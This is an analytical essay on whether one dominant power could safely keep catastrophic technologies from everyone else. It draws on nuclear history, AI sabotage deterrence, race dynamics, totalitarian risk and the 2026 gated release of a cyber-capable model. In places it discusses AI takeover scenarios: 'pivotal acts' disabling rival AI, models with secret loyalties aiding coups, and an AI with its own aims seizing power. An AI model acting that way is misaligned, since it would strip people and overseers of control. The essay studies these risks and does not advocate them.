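The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. It tried to keep both the secret and the materials from other countries. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, set out to control the world market in uranium ore through the Combined Development Trust (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014). In December 1945 he reported that the nations in the Trust controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it (Groves, 1945). Of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon mine commercially, 60 per cent were in South Africa, then part of the British Empire, and 40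 per cent were in Sweden.

American leaders were confident that what looked like an almost perfect monopoly of a scarce ingredient would last. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recalls that Groves expected a Soviet bomb to take 20 years and that President Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement. Intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb sooner, but they were also wrong. On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb, the CIA circulated a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

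Groves had counted existing mines and known deposits, but the Soviet Union evidently found enough ore elsewhere. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its bomb, but Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Perfect secrecy would therefore have extended the monopoly from four years to five or six.

The United States was better at detecting the Soviet test than at predicting it. According to the National Security Archive, a weather reconnaissance flight on 3 September led to the test's discovery. Stalin's government had not known that the United States could detect a distant nuclear explosion, and Truman's announcement probably stunned it. A would-be protector needs to know how close a rival is to success, and the American estimate was wrong by almost four years.

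### The Baruch Plan

While the monopoly lasted, the United States offered to give it up in return for international control. On 14 June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would control atomic energy and inspect every country, and violations would bring automatic punishment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee the elimination of its own stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

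The Soviet Union answered five days later with its own proposal. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the two sides disagreed about the order of steps. The Americans wanted controls first and would reduce their arsenal in stages as the controls took effect. The Soviets wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations about anything else. Each side had good reason to refuse the other's plan. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while its main rival was still armed, and the United States would have had to give up its only bargaining advantage before anyone had agreed to inspections. Neither changed its position for six months.

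At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and according to the Department of Energy's history, it had no prospect of being adopted by early 1947.

Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* discusses documents from Stalin's papers, which show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely. Molotov eventually persuaded him to accept permanent international inspection in principle, partly because the Soviet position looked weak without it. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later Andrei Gromyko, who had represented the Soviet Union on the UN Atomic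 Energy Commission, was certain that Stalin would never have given up that programme. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either.

CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), an American study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, finds that such cooperation is more likely when leaders take a long view, do not worry about relative material gains and find cheating hard to hide. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so its dispute with the Soviet Union was entirely about relative gains. A dominant protector would always negotiate from a similar lead, and those it wanted to restrain would always suspect that the rules were there to preserve that lead, as Molotov said of the Baruch Plan.

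### Russell's threat

If the Soviet Union would not agree to international control, the remaining way to keep it from the bomb was force. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, well known for opposing the First World War, argued for threatening to use force. In a May 1948 letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille*, Russell (1948) wrote that as soon as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch proposals, he had urged the countries favouring international control to form an alliance. He wanted them to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined them and let inspectors in.

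Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that it does not, because Russell proposed a conditional threat in order to avoid a war. Perkins (1994) also separates a conditional call for war from an unconditional one, but Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did call for preventive war. The letter supports the view that he proposed a conditional threat, but it also shows that by 1948 he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He thought the war worth fighting even if Western Europe was "lost to civilization for centuries".

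A monopoly of the bomb could achieve little. Military strategists had told Russell that neither air power nor atomic bombs could at that time prevent the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Russell added that the first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe, because Russia would be out of reach. The strategists advised waiting a few years, by which time they expected the West to be stronger and the Soviet Union still to have no bomb. The Soviet Union had the bomb less than 16 months after Russell wrote the letter.

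A protector with a much greater advantage might suffer far less from making such a threat. But Russell's case depended on a forecast of how long the advantage would last, and the experts he trusted got it wrong. An ultimatum may also start the war it was meant to prevent. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, preferred to invite the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, to go ahead without it in the hope that it would join later. This would have avoided the threat of war, but the Soviet Union could still have built its bomb in the meantime.

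### Two superpowers against the rest

More than thirty states have explored the possibility of nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) shows that the United States went to extraordinary lengths from the beginning of the nuclear age to slow, stop and reverse their spread. It used treaties, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action, on its friends as well as its enemies.

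According to Bell et al. (2023), the United States coerced or persuaded countries including West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan into ending their nuclear weapons programmes, and sanctions discouraged other states from starting one. But the United States also made deals with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan under which they had the bomb but did not advertise it. During the Cold War it sometimes tolerated Pakistan's efforts because Pakistan was a useful ally against the Soviet Union. A protector with other interests may not stop its friends from getting the technology.

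Eight states besides the United States have nuclear weapons today, and the world has survived that. If a single use of a weapon could devastate civilisation, its spread to eight more states would count as repeated failure to contain it.

The successes also depended on the Soviet Union. According to a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the two superpowers "colluded" to prevent proliferation because each wanted to keep the bomb from other states, including its own allies. Cameron similarly sees their arms control agreements as a joint tool for containing challenges to their dominance. Historians disagree about what drove them together. In another ISSF discussion, the reviewer Nuti thinks Gavin may slightly overemphasise continuity, and sees a marked American shift towards non-proliferation as the Soviet Union gradually reached strategic parity.

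If Nuti is right, the most successful programme of denial in history owed much of its strength to the loss of American dominance, because two rivals that could destroy each other shared an interest in keeping such weapons from everyone else. This supports the essay on offence-dominant weapons, which predicts a coalition of two, but gives little support to the idea that one power could deny the weapons to others alone.

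It also helped that fissile material was scarce and had to be produced in large plants, which inspectors could look for. Protection helped too, because the United States could ask allies to do without the bomb if it promised to defend them with its own. The ISSF review points out that these guarantees required the protector to have more nuclear weapons. Denial therefore reduced the number of nuclear states but added to the arsenals of those that remained.

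Trager draws on this history to argue that no country can stop future weapons from spreading by acting alone, because they will spread widely if even one powerful actor enables it. He also argues that some powerful states will refuse to give them up, since "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He therefore suggests authorising a small number of actors to develop a dangerous technology. They would have a reason to police everyone else to preserve their special status, and could offer security guarantees to countries that went without the technology.

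Advanced AI chips could be controlled somewhat like uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states should know where the chips are, trace their shipments and build in features that reveal their location. This could limit who trains the largest models. It does less once a model exists, because thieves can copy a model, which they can't do with plutonium. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want AI companies to guard their models against theft and block dangerous uses. Even then, great powers would share the job of keeping the technology from terrorists, and none would have a monopoly.

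### Why rivals would strike first

Suppose one state announced that it would build a shield against every missile, or an AI system stronger than all others, and promised to use it to protect the whole world. A rival might think there was a 20 per cent chance that the state would use the finished system to dictate terms as bad as defeat in a major war. Fighting such a war now to avoid a 20 per cent chance of an equally bad outcome later would make no sense. But if sabotage would stop the project and do the rival only a hundredth as much harm as the war, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of such terms was above 1 per cent. To be safe from sabotage, the state would therefore need its rivals to trust it almost completely.

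A rival that intends to act has to do so before the shield is finished. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this danger in missile defence, and in 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such systems, in effect agreeing that neither should become invulnerable.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to produce a similar stalemate, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. They rank the possible attacks by severity. A state would begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, perhaps by hackers who spoil a training run or insiders who tamper with the data. It could then launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the building or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

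They argue that a would-be monopolist could not hide from all this. Missiles can destroy a data centre above ground. One deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. They particularly criticise the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Satellites could easily see the site, and many of the necessary researchers would be Chinese nationals. China would not wait for the result, because it would have reason to fear for its survival whether the project kept control of its AI or lost it.

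Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments keep the stalemate from turning into war by making clear in advance how they would respond to each step, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, so that the site could keep its other secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the stalemate will give states time and reason to agree on verification, and do not intend it to last for decades.

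Deterrence by sabotage explains well why rivals would resist a protector, but it is less convincing as a prediction that they would succeed. A state would need to know how far its rival has got, and the CIA misjudged the Soviet bomb by almost four years even though a bomb programme needs mines and large factories. An AI project needs large data centres, which are visible, but a decisive improvement might be a better algorithm that runs on chips already in ordinary use. The state would also have to recognise when to act, but companies train larger models all the time for commercial reasons, and there is no agreed sign that such work has become a bid for dominance.

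States have also held back from preventive attacks that they had strong reasons to make. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments might be readier to sabotage AI projects, since sabotage might be cheaper and easier to deny than an air raid. But if the attacker is hard to identify, the victim may easily blame the wrong country. Sabotage also often only delays a project, because the saboteur has to ruin each new training run, and it comes too late once the developers have made copies of the model.

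If the threat of sabotage works, no state becomes the protector. If it works only some of the time, states that want the role have an incentive to hide their work and finish quickly, which favours the least open and least patient of them. Neither outcome helps the argument for unilateral defence much.

### A single decisive act

A would-be protector could try to avoid a long, visible struggle by acting suddenly. AI safety researchers use the term "pivotal act" for a single action that would end the danger from everyone else's AI, such as disabling the computers of every rival project at once. The essay on offence-dominant weapons comes close to recommending one. It treats the wide release of superintelligence as unsafe unless a central authority has built it first and used that lead to remove everyone else's ability to make weapons that cannot be defended against.

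There is a serious argument for one power keeping civilisation-destroying technology from everyone else. If several groups are about to build AI systems they cannot control, and one of those systems would kill everyone, then a group that could prevent it but does nothing has also made a choice. Persuading governments takes years, and there may not be enough time.

But the plan has effects long before anyone carries it out. If a company announces that it means to disable all its competitors, those competitors and governments will treat it as a threat and have reason to attack it or race against it. If it keeps the plan secret, a few people will be preparing to use force against the whole world without anyone's permission, and a leak would damage trust even more. Competitors that suspect such a plan have a reason to make one themselves.

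The group must also judge correctly that the danger is real, that its own AI is under control and that the act will work. If several groups could each perform a pivotal act, the most confident would decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A failed attempt might damage the world's computers but leave the dangerous projects intact in military bunkers, with their owners now at war.

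A successful pivotal act would not be enough by itself either. People would still know how to build the disabled systems, and they could buy or make new chips. The protector would therefore have to keep watching indefinitely and prevent anyone from rebuilding those systems.

### The race to become the protector

Several states or companies may each conclude that the world needs one protector and that they would be the safest choice. Only one can win, and haste makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials in a race for superintelligence might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. That is over 30,000 times the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first nuclear test, when some of the scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

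An invented example shows why sensible governments could end up there. Two states are building superintelligence. A careful project has a 2 per cent chance of losing control and a hurried one a 15 per cent chance. If both work at the same pace, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one hurries, it finishes first 90 per cent of the time. Each government counts a loss of control by anybody as a loss of 100 and a controlled victory by its rival as a loss of 50. Its expected losses are then:

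| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Government is careful | 26.5 | 52.0 |
| Government hurries | 18.6 | 36.3 |

Each side expects to lose less by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry. Each then expects to lose 36.3, compared with 26.5 if both were careful, and the chance that somebody loses control rises from 2 to 15 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how bad each government thinks the other's victory would be. If each put that loss at 5 instead of 50, hurrying alone would raise its expected loss from about 4.5 to about 14, and neither would have a reason to hurry unless it expected the other to. States race because they fear living under the winner. Premise 5 of the unilateral defence argument treats the protector's power as a drawback to weigh once protection is in place, but fear of that power also affects whether anyone can become the protector safely,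 which is part of premise 3.

Hendrycks and colleagues quote the warning that "superiority is not synonymous with security", and the example shows one way this can be true. The state that wins the race is ahead of its rival but may not be able to control the system it has just built, and the rush to win has made that control more doubtful.

Others would be less afraid if they had some assurance about what the winner could do to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for any one of them to take over and give each less reason to fear the others. It would also give more parties access to powerful systems, which a policy of denial is supposed to prevent.

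## What could the protector do to the people it protects?

A protector has to defeat any attack, whoever makes it and for whatever reason. A shield that stops terrorists' missiles will also stop missiles fired by rebels trying to free themselves, and if the protector keeps dangerous weapons from fanatics, it keeps them from resistance movements too. By definition, the protector can defend everyone without their help, so people cannot restrain it by refusing to help.

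Ordinary governments are weaker than a single protector would be, because foreign armies can defeat them, citizens can rebel, soldiers can refuse orders and unhappy people can move abroad. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government. Nor could people escape a protector that policed every country by moving, even if the countries kept their own parliaments.

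Such a protector could charge for its services, or withdraw them from a country that disobeyed. If it worked by interception, it would only have to let one attack through. It could also kill people itself. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. After three years of Khmer Rouge rule, a quarter of Cambodia's population was dead. The same death rate worldwide would kill about two billion people, well above Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation. A protector could therefore cause the kind of disaster it exists to prevent, even if its founders meant well.

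### One place to capture

A single world government has what Bostrom calls a "single point of failure". Suppose the world consists of 200 states of equal size, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of falling to fanatics. On average two fall each year, and people in the other 198 can take in refugees, stop trading with the new regimes or help their opponents. If there is only one state, with the same 1 per cent chance, the average number of people who come under the fanatics' rule each year is unchanged. But when that state falls, everyone comes under their rule at once, and there is no one outside to help.

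Bostrom says a harmful ideology or a special interest group could capture a global government. Even if nobody plans a takeover, he thinks such a government may be more likely than a national one to become rigidly bureaucratic and to drift away from the public interest.

Control of enormous force can change hands quickly. Bostrom notes that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the coup leaders held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases", which let leaders order a nuclear attack. The United States still had its own weapons, which limited what the plotters could have done with theirs, but anyone who captured a single protector would face no such rival.

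### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom uses the term "turnkey totalitarianism" for a surveillance system that a government keeps in reserve for emergencies, because building one is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. A would-be tyrant normally has to recruit informers, build prisons and take over the press, which gives opponents time to organise. According to Caplan, Nazi Germany tried to control nearly every area of life only in the last years of the Second World War. In a system like the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears cameras, and software that can recognise a person assembling a weapon can probably also recognise a person printing leaflets. Someone who took over such a system would mainly have to change the list of activities that the software reports.

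Bostrom quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory home cameras that the authorities may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect this rule for years. But the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government might misuse them out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in its own judgement. Even if the chance of misuse were half a per cent a year, it would add up to about 22 per cent over 50 years.

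Surveillance could also be oppressive without a tyrant. Bostrom worries that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone, and that people who think everything they say is on record may stick to safe, conventional opinions. He believes careful design might make such a system somewhat resistant to abuse, but leaves open how likely that is.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make an established tyranny last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks a totalitarian regime has more to fear from its own next leader than from its people.

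### A tyranny with no outside world

Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule, and Caplan sees every reason to think Hitler would otherwise have been dictator for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Economic failure alone did not bring down their regimes, which were very secure even while they were starving millions of people to death. Change came with their successors. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that ended in the collapse of the Soviet Union.

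Caplan argues that these leaders changed course largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior party members saw more of the outside world than anyone else, so the people best placed to inherit power were also the most likely to lose faith in the system. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done. But then it cannot borrow ideas from abroad, and it may eventually fall so far behind that other countries can overthrow it at little risk.

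A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its leaders would have no freer country to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Technology might solve the rest of the succession problem. Caplan suggests that brain scans could keep secret sceptics out of the ruling party, or that longer lifespans could keep one dictator in power indefinitely. An AI system that governed by fixed instructions would not age.

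Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He admits these figures involve a lot of guesswork. The evidence comes from a handful of regimes, and he counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point. The gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent is more informative than either number, because it shows how much of his worry comes from the loss of outside rivals.

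*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower because most long-lasting tyrannies would eventually end. This doesn't quite answer Caplan, whose estimate includes a regime that lasts 1,000 years and then falls. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, has a more useful test. A dystopia is an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, even if it eventually ends. If those chances are still open when it ends, it counts as a dark age instead.

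Caplan had published parts of the chapter on Econlib (2005), where one reader thought that a world government would be harder to turn into a tyranny because a despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for taking extra powers. A protector's leaders would have an excuse, because their job is to guard against people who want to destroy civilisation, and they can always claim that some of them are still at large.

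On Caplan's account, a dominant power that let other countries govern themselves would be less dangerous than a world government, because its leaders could still see other ways of living. But no foreign army could remove those leaders if they decided to end those other ways of living. Dividing the protector's role between the United States and China might not help. If both became totalitarian, neither would make the other look bad, and Caplan thinks a world split between a few such states would be more stable than the tyrannies of the twentieth century.

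Caplan expects a world government to come about democratically or not at all. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that the first country to achieve a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan thinks modern communications make it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly on the technology long enough to do this. If he is right, people have less reason to fear a protector of this kind, but only because no country could become one.

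### Rulers who need nobody

The leaders of the Soviet coup in August 1991 held the nuclear briefcases, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders of elite units refused to attack the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to help or warn the public. If AI systems can do their work, a small group, or even one person, could seize a state without them.

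For example, suppose a coup needs 1,000 helpers, each with a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.004 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only ten helpers, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that obey the head of an institution instead of the law, and about secret loyalties that someone could build into a model before an army adopts it. They also warn against giving a few people exclusive access to AI that could plan a coup, hack computers or design weapons. Defence by denial requires such exclusive access, so the better it works, the fewer people outside the protector have the means to resist insiders who seize control of it.

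Those insiders might not stay in charge for long. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that people who seize power with AI have to trust it, because they cannot easily also use other people to control it. An AI system with aims of its own could then take power for itself.

People could also lose control without a coup. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how people might gradually hand over decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. They call the result permanent human disempowerment, and note that people could still survive and even prosper.

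These arguments depend on AI being able to do most of the work of an army and a civil service, including physical work. No government can yet manage without people, so a protector that appeared soon would still need soldiers and staff, who could refuse to take part in a coup.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade the Soviet Union. Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan blames such errors partly on the concentration of power, which let one man's peculiarities decide the fate of millions, and partly on fear, because a subordinate who warns of disaster may look disloyal. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to transform the Chinese economy, caused a famine that killed 30 million people.

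A protector whose officials were afraid to report bad news might miss the attack it was supposed to stop, which matters for premise 4 of the unilateral defence argument, that the protector will protect everyone. Caplan adds that totalitarian governments are good at goals they can reach by brute force, citing how fast Stalin got the bomb. A totalitarian protector might therefore deal well with dangers its leaders had already recognised but be slow to notice new ones.

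Even a well-meaning protector with honest advisers would make mistakes. It might ban a field of medical research because it wrongly believed the work could lead to a deadly weapon. In a world of many independent states, one would probably continue the research and show that the fear was groundless. Under a single protector, people might die for generations of diseases the research would have cured, and nobody would know the ban was a mistake.

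A single authority would make fewer reckless decisions because it removes the unilateralist's curse, the risk that one over-optimistic individual acts alone. But it would also reject good ideas that somebody else would have tried, and its mistakes would affect everyone.

### The argument for an intrusive state

Huemer says he chose the title *The Case for Tyranny* partly to attract clicks. He defends "a pretty intrusive state", not concentration camps or a ban on criticising the government. He begins by estimating how many people could live in the future. If humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years, 100 trillion people will live in that period. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

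Huemer argues that freedom has been almost entirely good so far because individual criminals could not do much damage, but that this will change once one person can destroy the species. Banning particular technologies or building defences against them may fail because nobody can foresee every method of attack, so the remaining option is to watch everyone.

A reader objected that the state has historically been the best tool for a small group that wanted to ruin whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said this left open how to deal with dangerous individuals, and that "we need a solution to all the existential risks". His arithmetic also applies to his own solution. If a permanent tyranny would deprive humanity of most of its future, a one-in-a-million chance of tyranny is about as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. A vast future makes both dangers more important, but doesn't show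 which is greater.

Another of Huemer's readers argued that losing privacy need not lead to tyranny, because hunter-gatherers had no privacy and were not oppressed. But the members of a small band can all watch one another, whereas in a surveillance state officials watch the public and also control the police. Huemer wants officials to be monitored too, but that would help only if somebody had the power to act against them.

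Bostrom argues that a well-intentioned surveillance project started in a calm period may reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because it may pre-empt a worse project that would otherwise start in a crisis. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of such a crisis, and a system built in panic has a 30 per cent chance of ending in tyranny. The risk from waiting is then 15 per cent. An early project is safer if its own chance of ending in tyranny is 10 per cent, but more dangerous if it is 20 per cent. The argument works only if the early project is careful and stays that way under later governments.

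Bostrom says his case for surveillance and global government is conditional, and only as strong as the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of his paper, makes the same point in response to some critics' reading that he recommends these measures for every danger.

Caplan fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will persuade people to accept a world government, which may then become totalitarian. Few of the problems that drove people to extreme measures in the past were as intolerable as they seemed. But he accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. His disagreement with Huemer is therefore mostly about how likely doom is.

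### Would a little altruism be enough?

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that in a world made rich by AI, a little altruism among a few rulers would be enough to give everyone a good life, even under an extreme dictatorship. If output grew a hundredfold, for example, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the world produces today.

Less generous rulers might try to get rid of the altruists. According to the essay, the altruists could deter them by threatening to use weapons that nobody can defend against, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons stop the United States from imposing its will. This requires several rulers, each with their own weapons. If one person controls the protector, nobody else can make that threat.

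A commenter on the essay objects that many people's urge to "lord it over others" is much stronger than their altruism. Enormous wealth would make cruelty as cheap as kindness. Nobody has measured which impulse would be stronger in people with unlimited power, but those who want power most are more likely to get it. Caplan also writes that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn people into willing servants. Their rulers may have acted from a love of power or from belief in a cause.

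Comfort can also be temporary. According to the essay, inequality is not a problem as long as those at the bottom live well. The commenter argues that rich people always try to turn money into power, for example through lobbying and media ownership. People who depend on a ruler's generosity have no way to keep what they have if the ruler or a successor changes their mind.

### Rights and the power to threaten

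The same commenter thinks people gained rights by becoming able to harm the powerful. On this view, the powerful exploited the masses with impunity until firearms let a peasant learn to shoot a knight dead, and democracy exists because rulers had to take armed commoners seriously. The commenter thinks being useful gives much less protection, because "you can be mining for diamonds and still be a slave", and concludes that cheap weapons with no defence against them are a good thing, since they let ordinary people harm even the strongest powers.

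The history is more mixed than this. Firearms also equipped the armies of absolute monarchs and colonial empires, and in most countries women won the vote without an armed uprising. People have often gained rights through strikes and disobedience, which put pressure on rulers without killing them. But it is plausible that rulers treat people better when they have reason to fear them, and the example of North Korea supports this, since its citizens cannot deter a government that can deter the United States.

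The argument that armed citizens can resist their rulers fails for a weapon that kills everyone. A peasant with a gun could threaten a knight and spare his own family, but someone who releases a pathogen that kills everybody also kills the people whose rights he wanted to defend. Rulers know that an ordinary citizen who wants better treatment would never use such a weapon, so his threat is not credible. Only people who would rather see humanity die than submit can make a credible threat, so wide access to doomsday weapons would give power mainly to this group, the apocalyptic residual.

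People could try to make the threat believable with a device that goes off automatically if the government attacks them, but a faulty sensor could then end civilisation. Misuse would also be far more dangerous than with guns. A million rifles, each with a one-in-a-million chance of misuse per year, would cause about one shooting a year, but a million doomsday weapons with the same rate of misuse would probably end civilisation in the first year.

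The threat-value argument is more persuasive for weapons that do limited damage and that people can aim. It is a reason not to let a protector disarm everyone completely, because people who can still resist, strike or refuse orders have some influence over it. But a protector strong enough to stop every attack might ignore threats of that size. Several states with nuclear weapons could still deter it, as North Korea deters the United States, but it could not then protect everyone from those states.

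### How safe would the protector have to be?

A simple model with invented figures can show how the two dangers compare. Suppose that wide access to destructive technology carries a 1 per cent risk each year of destroying civilisation for good. Over 50 years, the chance of destruction is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5 per cent. A protector reduces the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, or 4.9 per cent over 50 years, but it may itself become a permanent tyranny. In this model, that tyranny would be exactly as bad as destruction.

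If p is the yearly risk without the protector, r the yearly risk with it and T the chance that it becomes a permanent tyranny at some point in the 50 years, a good outcome with the protector has a probability of (1 − T)(1 − r)^50. Without it, the probability is (1 − p)^50. The protector is the better choice only if

T < 1 − ((1 − p)/(1 − r))^50.

| Yearly risk without a protector | Yearly risk with a protector | Destruction within 50 years without it | Destruction within 50 years with it | Highest acceptable chance of permanent tyranny |
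|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 39.5% | 4.9% | 36% |
| 0.5%, because other defences halve the 1% | 0.1% | 22.2% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 4% |

In the first case, people should accept a protector even if it has a one-in-three chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the original danger is ten times smaller, even a one-in-twenty chance is too high. The middle row shows that if other defences could halve the danger without a protector, the protector would have to be about twice as safe to be worth having.

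Even a 36 per cent limit allows each leader only a small risk. If the protector gets a new leader every five years, ten people will lead it in 50 years, and each can have at most a 4.4 per cent chance of making it a permanent tyranny. The model assumes the protector is already in place. If the race to become the protector had a 10 per cent chance of causing an equally disastrous war, the limit would fall from 36 to 29 per cent.

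For comparison, Ord puts the chance of human extinction or irreversible social collapse this century at one in six. *The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies, notes that if this risk stayed constant, it would reach 84 per cent over 1,000 years. That rate is about 0.18 per cent a year, or 9 per cent over 50 years. If a protector cut the 50-year risk by nine-tenths, the limit on the risk of tyranny would be about 8 per cent. Ord's figure covers every cause of catastrophe, so the limit for weapons in many hands alone would be lower.

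Caplan's estimates are surprisingly favourable to the protector. Spread evenly over 1,000 years, his 25 per cent chance of tyranny in a world with only one country comes to about 0.03 per cent a year, or 1.4 per cent over 50 years. That is below every limit in the table. But he had in mind a world government that begins democratically, which may be much safer than a protector that takes control in an emergency and no longer needs human soldiers. He also saw less danger for a protector to remove. After reading all of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that only nuclear war gave him pause. A protector with his rate of tyranny would be worthwhile only if it reduced the yearly risk of destruction by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

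The result depends heavily on the assumption that tyranny and destruction are equally bad. 80,000 Hours thinks a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse, while a tyranny that left humanity's prospects intact would be less bad. Civilisational devastation could also be less bad than extinction, because the survivors might rebuild. If such a disaster is a tenth as bad as permanent tyranny, the limit in the first row of the table drops from 36 to 3.5 per cent.

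Nobody can yet estimate the main inputs with any confidence. The yearly risk from wide access depends on how many people would use weapons that do not exist yet, and past attacks are little guide to that number. No protector has ever existed, so there are no data on how far one would reduce the risk or how often one would become a tyrant. Sienicki and Sienicki analyse the steps that could lead to a catastrophe and give no numerical probability of extinction. It is also unclear how long a tyranny backed by advanced AI would last, since all recorded tyrannies depended on people who could die, change their minds or refuse to obey.

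## What happened when the strongest AI models were restricted to a few in 2026?

In 2026 AI companies and the US government applied a small part of the unilateral defence argument. They used gated release to keep the strongest AI models away from people who might attack computers with them, while selected organisations repaired their software.

The danger was much smaller than the one in the full argument. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the best-known scheme, puts the cost of all cybercrime at around $500 billion a year. That is well under 1 per cent of world GDP, whereas Bostrom's threshold is a fall in world GDP of more than half. There were also several gatekeepers, and none could stop a rival from building an equally capable model. They also couldn't protect people without help from those who write and use the software.

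The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether one power could keep a weapon from everyone else. It better tests premise 4 of the unilateral defence argument, that whoever has the advantage will use it on everyone's behalf.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the scheme on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic said that such models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws.

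Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million worth of free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many others to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. The plan was to repair as much software as possible before then.

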